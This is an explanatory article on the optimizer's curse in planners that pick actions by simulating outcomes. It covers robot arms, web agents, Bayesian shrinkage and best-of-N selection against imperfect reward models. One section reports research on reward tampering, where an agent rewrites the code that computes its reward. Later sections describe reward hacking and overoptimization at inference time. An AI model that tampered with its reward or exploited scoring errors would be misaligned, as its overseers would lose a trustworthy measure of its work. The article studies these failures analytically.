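# The optimizer's curse in planners that choose among simulated outcomes

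## Choosing actions by simulating them first

The optimizer's curse is that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high. This applies to a growing number of AI agents, including robots and programs that operate websites, that choose actions by simulating them first. Such an agent uses a learned model to predict the result of each of many possible actions, then takes the action with the best predicted result. The model makes mistakes, and the agent is more likely to choose an action when the model predicts a better result than the action would actually produce.

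Simulation is attractive where real trials are expensive or irreversible. A robot arm that tested every grip on a real cup would break many cups. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that a web agent often cannot undo steps such as submitting an order or creating an account.

### The planning loop

A robot arm in a kitchen, for example, might have to pick up a cup and put it on a shelf. The arm has a camera and a goal picture that shows the cup on the shelf. Its planner, the part of the software that chooses actions, works in four steps.

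1. It proposes N candidates. A candidate is one action or one sequence of actions, such as lowering the hand, closing the gripper on the rim, lifting, moving to the shelf and letting go.
2. For each candidate, a simulator (also called a world model) predicts what would follow. The number of future steps it predicts is the depth, d.
3. A scoring function turns each predicted outcome into a number, the score, for instance by measuring how closely the predicted scene resembles the goal picture.
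4. The arm executes the candidate with the highest score.

Many planners execute only the first action of the chosen sequence, then take a new camera image and plan again so that they can correct a bad plan.

The example is close to a real experiment. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video model with an added predictor that forecasts the effect of an arm's actions, trained on 23,000 recorded robot movements. The model controlled arms in two laboratories that were absent from those recordings. It received three goal pictures in turn (the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination, the cup in place), and the arm in each laboratory moved the cup successfully in eight of ten trials. The easiest grasp puts one finger inside the cup and closes on the rim, and a slightly inaccurate action makes the gripper miss the rim.

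WebDreamer, a web agent built by Gu and colleagues, runs much the same loop in words. It prompts a language model for a few candidate clicks or search terms and discards the irrelevant ones. A language model then describes how the page would change after each remaining candidate and rates the described outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent averages several ratings for each candidate and takes the action with the highest average.

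### Three kinds of simulator

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what a world model is. A planner needs it only to predict what will follow from an action. Three forms of world model are in use today.

- Latent visual world models predict a compressed numerical description of the future camera image, which the planner compares with the same kind of description of the goal picture.
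- Video generators predict the future images themselves, and a further model or a further output rates them.
- Language models describe the next state in text, such as the page that a click would open; Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define them as functions from a state and an action to a text about the state that follows.

The form of the prediction affects how many candidates a planner can evaluate in a given time. On one graphics card, the latent model in *V-JEPA 2* took 16 seconds to choose an action from 8,000 simulated candidates, while a video generator called Cosmos took four minutes for 800. The latent model therefore handled about 500 candidates a second and Cosmos about three. Part of this gap has other causes, since models compared in this way also differ in predictor size, training data and how actions enter the model, as *LaLa-World* (2026)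 points out.

### Score, true value and error

Write S(a) for the score of candidate a, and V(a) for its true value, the value its outcome would have if the arm really carried it out. The difference between them is the error:

S(a) = V(a) + e(a)

A positive e(a) from the simulator is an overrating error. Suppose value means the chance that the cup ends up upright on the shelf, and the arm has three candidate actions. The numbers are invented.

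| Candidate | True value | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow grasp by the rim | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| Grasp around the body | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.70 |
| Quick grasp by the handle | 0.40 | +0.50 | 0.90 |

The planner chooses the handle, which results in both disappointment and regret. Disappointment is the chosen candidate's score minus its true value, here 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, which is the winner's error. Regret is the best available candidate's true value minus the chosen candidate's true value, here 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40.

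Adding 0.05 to all three errors raises disappointment to 0.55, but the handle still wins, so regret doesn't change. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same decomposition for robot planners, with costs instead of scores (lower is better). They also observe that an error shared by all candidates doesn't change the choice. The decision-relevant error is the part that can change which candidate ranks first.

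Mistakes like the one about the handle do occur. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, describes a robot that opens a plastic bag by its slider. When its simulator had been trained only on demonstrations, it could fail to predict that the gripper would lose the slider. After further training on the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, the simulator predicted the slip more accurately.

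### Simulator error and scoring error

The error e(a) has two possible sources. Let o(a) be the real outcome of a candidate, ô(a) the outcome that the simulator predicts, and f the scoring function. The planner computes S(a) = f(ô(a)), so the error splits into two parts:

e(a) = [f(ô(a)) − f(o(a))] + [f(o(a)) − V(a)]

The first bracket is simulator error, the change in score that comes from predicting the wrong outcome. This happens when the handle slips in reality but holds in the simulation. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another hypothetical case, in which a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, the simulator predicts a clear path, and the planner takes it. The second bracket is scoring error, which remains even when the prediction is perfect. For example, the simulator may correctly predict a cup balanced on the edge of the shelf, but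 a scoring function that compares pictures may rate that almost as highly as a cup standing safely.

The planner cannot separate the two because each candidate's score combines their sum with the true value in a single number. Separating them would require o(a), which the planner can observe only by acting. Even then, it observes the real outcome of only one candidate, and it has no independent measure of V(a) to compare with the score.

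Researchers can execute every candidate when they can reset the test environment. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed all 64 candidates from the last round of a planner's search in each of 144 episodes per task. They then ranked the candidates twice with the same scoring function, once on the predicted outcomes and once on the real ones. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than a random pick. In PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a spot in a maze, ranking by real outcomes cut regret from 0.61 to 0.06. In Push-T, where a pusher moves a T-shaped block into position, it cut regret only from 0.58 to 0.53. Prediction errors therefore caused most of the regret in PointMaze, while the scoring function caused most of it in Push-T, even though both tasks used the same type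 of simulator and the same scoring rule.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) removed simulator error by letting the planner use the test environment itself as its simulator. On sixteen simulated robot tasks, they scored candidates by the true distance of the hand and objects from a target. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when the target was twenty steps away. With the learned simulator, it succeeded in 40% at twenty steps, so exact prediction raised the success rate by only one percentage point. Distance is a poor score here because progress can require a detour. For example, an arm that has to put a cup on a shelf may first have to move away from the shelf to fetch the cup.

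Research on video generators has made less progress in separating prediction errors from scoring errors. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested many ways of rating predicted images and found that the ratings often missed the successful candidate. They leave open whether the predicted images failed to show what set that candidate apart or the ratings overlooked it. Terminology also varies. Jia and colleagues use "scoring failure" for any case in which the planner's score ranks a failing candidate above a known solution, whether the error lies in the prediction or the score.

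### Where the candidates come from

Planners differ most in step 1 of the loop. The simplest method, one-shot best-of-N, draws N candidates from a fixed source, scores them all once, and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Cosmos Policy* the source is a policy, a model that has learned from demonstrations to propose actions directly. It proposes several short action sequences, and a second copy of the model with further training predicts the future state and its value for each. The robot then executes the sequence with the highest predicted value. Because the proposals do not depend on the scores, simulator errors can cause a bad proposal to be chosen but cannot add bad proposals to the set.

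The cross-entropy method (CEM) generates its own candidate action sequences. It starts from a broad random distribution over sequences, simulates and scores a batch, keeps the few best, fits the distribution to those and draws the next batch from it. In the cup example, the first batch would move the arm in all directions, and the last would consist of near-copies of one reach. *RoboJEPA* (2026) lists CEM among the widely used methods for this kind of planning. A typical setting, which Jia and colleagues used, has 30 rounds of 300 sequences with the best ten kept each time, or 9,000 scored candidates for a single plan. The robot then often executes the average of the last round's best sequences, and Zhang and Li note that the planner has never scored this average.

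Tree search builds its candidates, the paths through the tree, one action at a time. It simulates several first actions, scores the resulting states, extends the promising ones by a second action, and so on. This is meant to avoid simulating every sequence, since ten possible actions per step give a million sequences at depth six. MuZero, a game-playing system, learned a simulator made for tree search that predicts rewards and values without reproducing the screen image. *Lookahead-R* (2026) names Tree of Thoughts, RAP and LATS as prominent examples of tree search among language agents. LATS uses Monte Carlo tree search, which decides from repeated trial runs which branch to extend next.

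In best-of-N, the candidates exist before the planner computes any score, but in CEM and tree search, early scores determine which candidates the planner tries later. If the planner overrates a candidate in the first round, it can spend much of the remaining search near that candidate. The error bounds that Jia and colleagues prove assume a fixed set of candidates, so for CEM they treat the bounds as predictions to test rather than guarantees.

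### The link to reward tampering

AI safety researchers have proposed evaluating simulated futures as a remedy for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing its task, for example by rewriting the program that computes the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse the proposal, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, that an agent should evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. A future in which the agent has rewritten that function then gets no extra reward, because it is still scored with the current one. They show that the incentive to tamper with the function disappears if the agent plans as though the function will never change, if rewards depend only on the state of the world, and if the function can affect the world only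 through the agent's actions. This approach relies more heavily on prediction. Their algorithm uses a predictive model to add up the reward that each possible policy would collect, then chooses the policy with the highest total, so an agent with no incentive to tamper can still choose a harmful plan that its simulator overrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable once the set of policies is large. The reward function may also score outcomes wrongly, since Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good one.

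### Number, depth and accuracy

Three quantities determine how far such a planner goes wrong. The first is N, the number of candidates, which ranges from four in the robot trials of Yuan and colleagues to thousands per plan with CEM. More candidates give the planner more chances to find both good actions and overrated ones. If the planner selects hard enough on an imperfect score, true value can fall while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization.

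The second is depth. WebDreamer simulates one action ahead in its main experiments, while the planners that Jia and colleagues studied simulate six planning steps ahead, each made of five smaller movements. A deeper simulation can reach the point where the cup stands on the shelf, but each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors can build up.

The third is the simulator's accuracy, but average accuracy can be misleading. A simulator that gets the colour of the kitchen wall wrong for every candidate may do no harm, whereas one that is wrong only about the handle makes the arm fail to grasp the cup. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training: a predicted page should help distinguish the outcomes of competing actions, not just reproduce the page's format.

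## The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it arises even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error would average zero over many repetitions of the analysis. They work in decision analysis, where, for example, consultants estimate the value of several investments and a company chooses the one with the highest estimate. They define true value as what an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. A planner that scores N candidates is in much the same position as the company.

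### Earlier versions of the idea

Oil companies encountered a close relative of this effect first. According to Thaler (1988), three engineers at Atlantic Richfield (Arco), Capen, Clapp and Campbell, introduced it in the literature in 1971 as the winner's curse. AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* reports that Arco had won everything it bid for at one sale of drilling leases, which strained its budget for a couple of years. When several companies estimate the oil under the same tract, the most optimistic one tends to win. A company's estimates can be right on average over all the tracts it bids for and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* derives this from a mathematical model of bidding. Thaler describes a classroom version in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid is usually well below the value of the coins, but the winning bid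 exceeds it.

In an auction, many bidders estimate the same prize, whereas the optimizer's curse concerns one decision maker who estimates many options. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites two works closer to that case. K. C. Brown's 1974 note describes an apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects. Harrison and March wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", the gap between the outcome of a decision and the estimate behind it, and Smith and Winkler adopted their term. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer’s curse*, that he and two colleagues independently published a similar analysis in 2007, for decision trees with many two-way choices.

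### Why selection creates a bias

The proof is short. Let m be the option with the highest true value and k the option with the highest score, which the planner chooses. Then

S(k) − V(k) ≥ S(k) − V(m) ≥ S(m) − V(m)

The first step holds because V(m) is at least V(k), and the second because S(k) is at least S(m). The left side is the disappointment, and the right side is the error in option m's score. That error averages zero because the scores don't affect which option is truly best, so the average disappointment is zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about the paper, adds that the average is exactly zero only if the planner is certain to pick the best option.

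This argument doesn't require normal distributions, independent errors or errors of equal size, but it requires an unbiased score for the best option, which a learned simulator doesn't guarantee. A simulator may also make the same error every time it evaluates the same plan in the same situation, so for planners it often makes more sense to average over many plans and situations than over repeated estimates of one plan.

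Smith and Winkler's first example, reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), has three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest of three such draws averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With four options the average disappointment is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. Regret is zero in every case because the options are equally good.

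Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, because the best option is then chosen more often and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler showed this with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in their simulation made the decline look much too steep. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected numbers. Ben-Haim's lecture notes still contain the old ones.

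| Gap Δ between true values | Disappointment, 2006 paper | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The correction matters in practice. When the gaps between options are as large as a typical error (Δ = 1), the decision maker picks the best option almost three times out of four but still overestimates its value by about half a standard deviation.

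### How the maximum grows with N

Let m_N be the average of the highest of N independent standard normal draws. It has no simple exact formula, but computers can calculate it to any accuracy. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it up to N = 200, and the value for N = 1,000 below comes from the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. Many texts approximate m_N as √(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm.

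| N | m_N | √(2 log N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

Like m_N, the approximation grows more and more slowly as N increases, but it is 39% too high at N = 10 and still 11% too high at N = 10,000. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against using it unless N is enormous. They recommend the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.56/N. For N = 50 this gives 2.28, while the exact value is 2.25 and the square root gives 2.80.

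If all candidates have the same true value, the average disappointment is m_N times the standard deviation of the errors. Increasing the number of such candidates from 10 to 1,000 roughly doubles a planner's average disappointment without improving the true value of its choice.

### When the candidates really differ

Candidates in a real search differ in quality, so a larger set is more likely to contain a very good one. To compare the two effects, suppose that the candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation t. Suppose also that the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and are independent of the true values and of each other.

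Because S = V + e, the scores have variance t² + s² and standard deviation √(t² + s²). The highest of N scores therefore averages √(t² + s²) · m_N. The next step is to work out how much of a high score is real. For normal distributions, the answer is the share of the variance that comes from the true values: a candidate with score S has an expected true value of S · t²/(t² + s²). The rest of its score is error. Multiplying the average top score by each share gives

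true value of the chosen candidate = t²/√(t² + s²) · m_N

disappointment = s²/√(t² + s²) · m_N

With t = s = 1, half of every score is error on average:

| N | Score of the chosen candidate | Its true value | Disappointment | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates more than doubles both the disappointment and the true value of the chosen candidate, so the planner's choice improves even as its forecast gets worse. The choice still improves with a much poorer simulator. If the errors are three times as large as the real differences (t = 1, s = 3), the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has an average score of about 10.2 and an average true value of only 1.0, which is still twice the 0.5 that the planner would get from ten candidates.

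Regret also grows, from 0.45 to 0.95 in the table's example, because the best available candidate improves faster than the chosen one. The planner obtains a constant fraction of the best available value, t/√(t² + s²), or 71% when t = s. A larger search has done harm only if the true value of the chosen candidate has fallen, which rising disappointment or regret does not prove.

The optimizer's curse alone doesn't make a planner's choices worse. Gelman makes the same point about decision trees, saying that the curse makes the estimated result too optimistic but the decisions need not be bad. This also holds beyond normal distributions. If candidates come independently from a fixed source, and a higher score always goes with an equal or higher expected true value, then adding candidates cannot lower the expected true value of the choice. Extra candidates can do harm only where that relation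 breaks down, for example because errors vary more among bad plans than among good ones, so that the very highest scores belong mostly to bad plans.

### Smith and Winkler's remedy

Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as noisy evidence of an option's true value. The decision maker first specifies a prior, the probability distribution of the true values before any scores are available, and a second distribution that describes how far scores tend to be from the true values. Bayes' rule combines both distributions with the observed scores to give each option a posterior mean, which is its expected true value given those scores. The decision maker then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean.

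Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the disappointment because the posterior mean is correct on average for a given set of scores, and the choice depends only on those scores. An unbiased score is instead correct on average for a given true value, which the decision maker doesn't know. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the method also can't make the choice worse on average. Whatever the scores are, the option with the highest posterior mean has at least as high an expected true value as the option with the highest score.

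In the normal model with prior mean μ, the correction is

posterior mean = μ + t²/(t² + s²) · (S − μ)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards μ. With t = s = 1 and μ = 0, it halves each score, so the winner among ten candidates goes from 2.18 to 1.09, which is its expected true value. Shrinking all ten scores by the same factor corrects the forecast without changing which candidate wins. The corrected forecast is still useful to an agent that can stop and ask for help, because the agent has to judge whether its best plan is good enough.

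Shrinkage can change the choice when errors differ in size. Suppose the robot arm's designers know from experience that grasps succeed 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between grasps. If the errors of all three scores also have a standard deviation of 0.20, each score moves halfway to 0.60 and the handle still has the highest score. Suppose instead that the simulator was trained on many rim and body grasps but few handle grasps, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.10 for the rim and body and 0.40 for the handle. The rim and body scores then move only 20% of the way to 0.60, while the handle score moves 80% of the way.

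| Candidate | True value | Score | Corrected, equal errors | Corrected, unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow grasp by the rim | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Grasp around the body | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Quick grasp by the handle | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The handle falls from first place to last, so the arm grasps the rim. A comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the paper, contains a similar puzzle with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labeled 50. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. These nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so the first box, with its lower but more reliable label, is a better choice than the one labeled 60.

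### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim accepts that the remedy works in theory but objects that the decision maker rarely has the distributions it needs. The objection matters because the guarantee of zero disappointment holds only if the prior matches the distribution of the true values. In the earlier example of ten candidates with t = s = 1, a planner that assumes t = 2 shrinks the top score of 2.18 only to 1.74, and its disappointment is still 0.65. If it assumes t = 0.5, it shrinks the score to 0.44 and underestimates its choice by 0.65. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that assuming too wide a prior is the more common mistake, because people express ignorance with a wide prior, and a very wide prior barely shrinks the scores.

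A mistake of this kind makes only the forecast wrong when the errors are equal in size, but it can also lead to the wrong choice when they are unequal. If the arm's designers assume a standard deviation of 1 between grasps instead of 0.20, the corrected values are about 0.75 for the rim and 0.86 for the handle, so the arm reaches for the handle again.

One answer is to estimate the prior from the scores themselves, an approach known as empirical Bayes. In the box example, the dice give the labels an error variance of 66.5, and the nine uncertain labels have a variance of 71.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The shrinkage factor is 5/71.5, or 0.07. Shrinking the label of 60 toward the nine labels' average of 48.6 gives an estimate of 49.4, just below the certain 50. The margin is small because the nine labels happen to be too high on average.

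The calculation works because anyone can compute the error variance of dice. A planner can measure the variance of its scores across hundreds of candidates, but that variance is t² + s², and the scores alone do not show how much of it is error. To find s, someone has to compare scores with real results or use a substitute, such as the disagreement among an ensemble of simulators.

Even a well-estimated prior can mislead if it has the wrong form. Chen (2022) examines textbook empirical Bayes, which assumes that the size of an option's error is unrelated to its true value. Data contradict this assumption in many settings, and Chen warns that imposing it can harm decisions. It could easily fail for a simulator, for instance if unusual grasps are both less successful and less familiar. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, examines the claim that a Bayesian can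 ignore how an option was selected. He finds that with a hierarchical prior, which treats the prior's own parameters as uncertain, the conclusions depend to a disturbing degree on how the analyst specifies it. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior when the average true value is unknown. Their prior shrinks the scores towards a mixture of a prior guess and the average score.

Ben-Haim prefers a rule without a prior. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be off by the most and still meet that minimum, with the error measured in units of that option's typical error. If the minimum success rate for the cup is 0.50, the estimate could be off by 2.5 units for the rim grasp, 2 for the body grasp and 1 for the handle grasp, so the arm again picks the rim. The rule still requires knowing the typical size of each option's error, and someone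 also has to choose the minimum.

A second, independent estimate can also correct the forecast without a prior. If a planner chooses with one set of scores and forecasts with another set whose errors are unrelated to the first, the forecast of the winner is unbiased, but the second set doesn't help with the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several such corrections and finds that splitting the data in this way does best when the options are similar, while resampling methods often have low error when the options differ moderately. Independence is hard to achieve with simulators because two models that learned from the same recordings are likely to overrate some of the same plans.

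### Errors that candidates share

The normal model above assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which is rarely true. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field, all valued with the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good.

The effect appears even with two options of equal true value, when each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75% of cases, and the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If both errors always go the same way, the chosen estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the average disappointment is zero. If they always go opposite ways, the decision maker always picks the option whose estimate is too high, and the disappointment is the full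 amount.

As in the cup example, an error common to all candidates leaves the choice unchanged. If each error is e(a) = c + u(a), where c is the same for every candidate, c cancels when the planner compares two scores:

S(a) − S(b) = [V(a) − V(b)] + [u(a) − u(b)]

The remaining error, u, is the decision-relevant error. If c makes up a share ρ of the error variance, then (1 − ρ)s² replaces s² in both formulas of the normal model. With t = s = 1, ten candidates and ρ = 0.5, average disappointment drops from 1.09 to 0.63 and the true value of the choice rises from 1.09 to 1.26, even though each score is as inaccurate as before. This calculation assumes that c averages zero over many decisions. Constant optimism, like the extra 0.05 in the cup example, would add its full amount to the disappointment.

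An error that only some candidates share biases the comparison between them and the rest. A simulator that exaggerates the grip of the fingers on thin handles will overrate every handle grasp by a similar amount. This does no harm when the planner compares handle grasps with each other, but it gives all of them an advantage over the rim grasps. The errors of a hundred small variations of the handle grasp are also not independent, so m_N with N = 100 would overstate how much optimism the selection adds.

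## Best-of-N selection against an imperfect reward model

In the normal model of the optimizer's curse, adding candidates makes the forecast worse but never the choice. Experiments on language models show that adding candidates can also make the choice worse. In best-of-N, a language model generates N answers to the same question, and the answer kept is the one that scores highest on a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Generating and scoring answers takes little compute, so researchers have studied the effect with up to tens of thousands of candidates.

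### Measuring selection pressure

N is an awkward measure of selection strength because going from 1 candidate to 10 changes the result far more than going from 1,000 to 1,010. Researchers usually report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which for best-of-N measures how far the probability distribution of selected answers is from that of the source's ordinary answers. It is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability before. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero nats means no selection.

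The value follows from the ranks of the answers. Let u be the share of the source's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, u has the density N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 answers must all score lower. The logarithm of this density is log N + (N − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/N for the winner. Therefore

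KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats for N = 1,000, so using 100 times as many candidates adds only 4.5 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula for KL divergence, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. At most, best-of-N always gives the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is accurate when the N draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. It is therefore more accurate for a robot arm, whose action sequences vary continuously, than for a web agent that chooses among five buttons.

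### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring overoptimization takes more human judgements than most researchers can pay for, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the pairs to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N with each proxy and checked the gold scores of the winning answers.

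The proxy score kept rising with N, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the gold score, measured from the source's average:

gold score = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α sets how steeply the score rises at the start, and β sets how strongly it bends down later. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. For instance, if the score peaked at N = 10, selecting with the reward model would be no better than picking at random by about N = 740. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

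Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve them. A larger answering model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In these experiments, the useful amount of selection depended much more on the reward model than on the answering model.

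In one test question, Gao and colleagues asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The winner among ten answers was "A sponge". From N = 100 to N = 1,000, the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. At N = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score slightly higher than the sponge's. So the smooth curve describes averages over many questions, and the gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want.

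Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall. For such errors, Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage formula as in the normal model, and under that formula the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score.

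Newer experiments replace the gold model with questions that have a known correct answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a three-billion-parameter language model and an openly available reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

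A single peak is common but not certain. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible curves for the average true reward as N grows: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. Their theorem excludes all other curves for any true reward with a limited range, but this claim is too strong. Suppose that answers are correct below the 90th percentile of scores, wrong from the 90th to the 99.9th, correct from the 99.9th to the 99.999th, and wrong above that. Best-of-N is then right 90% of the time at N = 1, 7% at N = 30, 92% at N = 3,000 and almost never at N = 1,000,000. The theorem holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases.

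### A bound with two opposing terms

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use four assumptions to prove bounds that, unlike a fitted curve, explain how the best N depends on the reward model's accuracy.

- The N answers are independent draws from one fixed source.
- True rewards and scores both lie between 0 and a maximum R.
- The reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the source's answers. That is, the squared error averages ε² over answers as the source normally produces them.
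- There is a better source to compete with, and the coverage C measures how well the actual source covers its answers. C is the average, over the better source's answers, of their probability under the better source divided by their probability under the actual one.

If the better source picks evenly from the best tenth of the actual source's answers, each of those answers is ten times as likely as it is under the actual source, so C = 10. A larger C means good answers are rarer in the actual source.

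Regret here is the average true reward of the better source minus that of the answer best-of-N selects. Once N is larger than roughly C · log(R/ε), and apart from a constant factor, regret is at most

R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε

The coverage term, R · C · log(R/ε)/N, reflects the risk that none of the N answers is as good as those of the better source. Each extra draw reduces this risk, and the term falls as 1/N.

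The error term, √N · ε, grows with N. An answer has only N chances to be drawn, so best-of-N can make it at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw. The mean squared error on selected answers is therefore at most N times the mean squared error on answers drawn without selection, or N · ε², which gives a root mean squared error of at most √N · ε. The error reaches this limit only if the reward model is accurate on nearly all answers and badly wrong on a few rare ones that it scores highly.

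The two terms are equal when N is about (R · C · log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), which Huang and colleagues give as the best choice. The table illustrates this with R = 1 and C = 10. It omits constant factors, so only the pattern and rough size of the numbers matter.

| N | Coverage term, ε = 0.01 | Error term, ε = 0.01 | Bound, ε = 0.01 | Bound, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
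| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 1,680 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The best N is about 277 when the reward model's error ε is 0.01, and about 1,680 when ε is 0.001. Making the reward model ten times as accurate therefore raises the best N about sixfold and cuts the bound to a quarter of its value. Choosing too large an N raises the bound only slightly. At ε = 0.01, the bound goes from 0.33 with 277 candidates to 0.36 with 1,000.

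Huang and colleagues also prove that the bound cannot be much better in general. For large enough N, they construct a problem on which best-of-N has a regret of at least about √N · ε, so a better proof could not remove the error term. They also show that for every N there is a problem on which its regret is at least about ε^(2/3), even with good coverage. No selection method can guarantee a regret below about √C · ε, a limit that their own, more pessimistic selection rule attains. For ε = 0.001 and a small C, the regret is roughly 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the best possible method.

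These are worst cases, and many problems are easier. If no answer is more than C times as likely under the better source, the coverage term falls exponentially instead of as 1/N, and the best N is about C · log(R/ε). The example of the best tenth meets this condition, so it needs about 46 candidates at ε = 0.01 and 69 at ε = 0.001, and best-of-N comes close to the best any method can do.

In their experiments, whether a very large N did harm depended on the reward model. With N = 8,192 on GSM8K and answers generated by Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, selection by the smallest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a random answer. Selection by the other three raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%.

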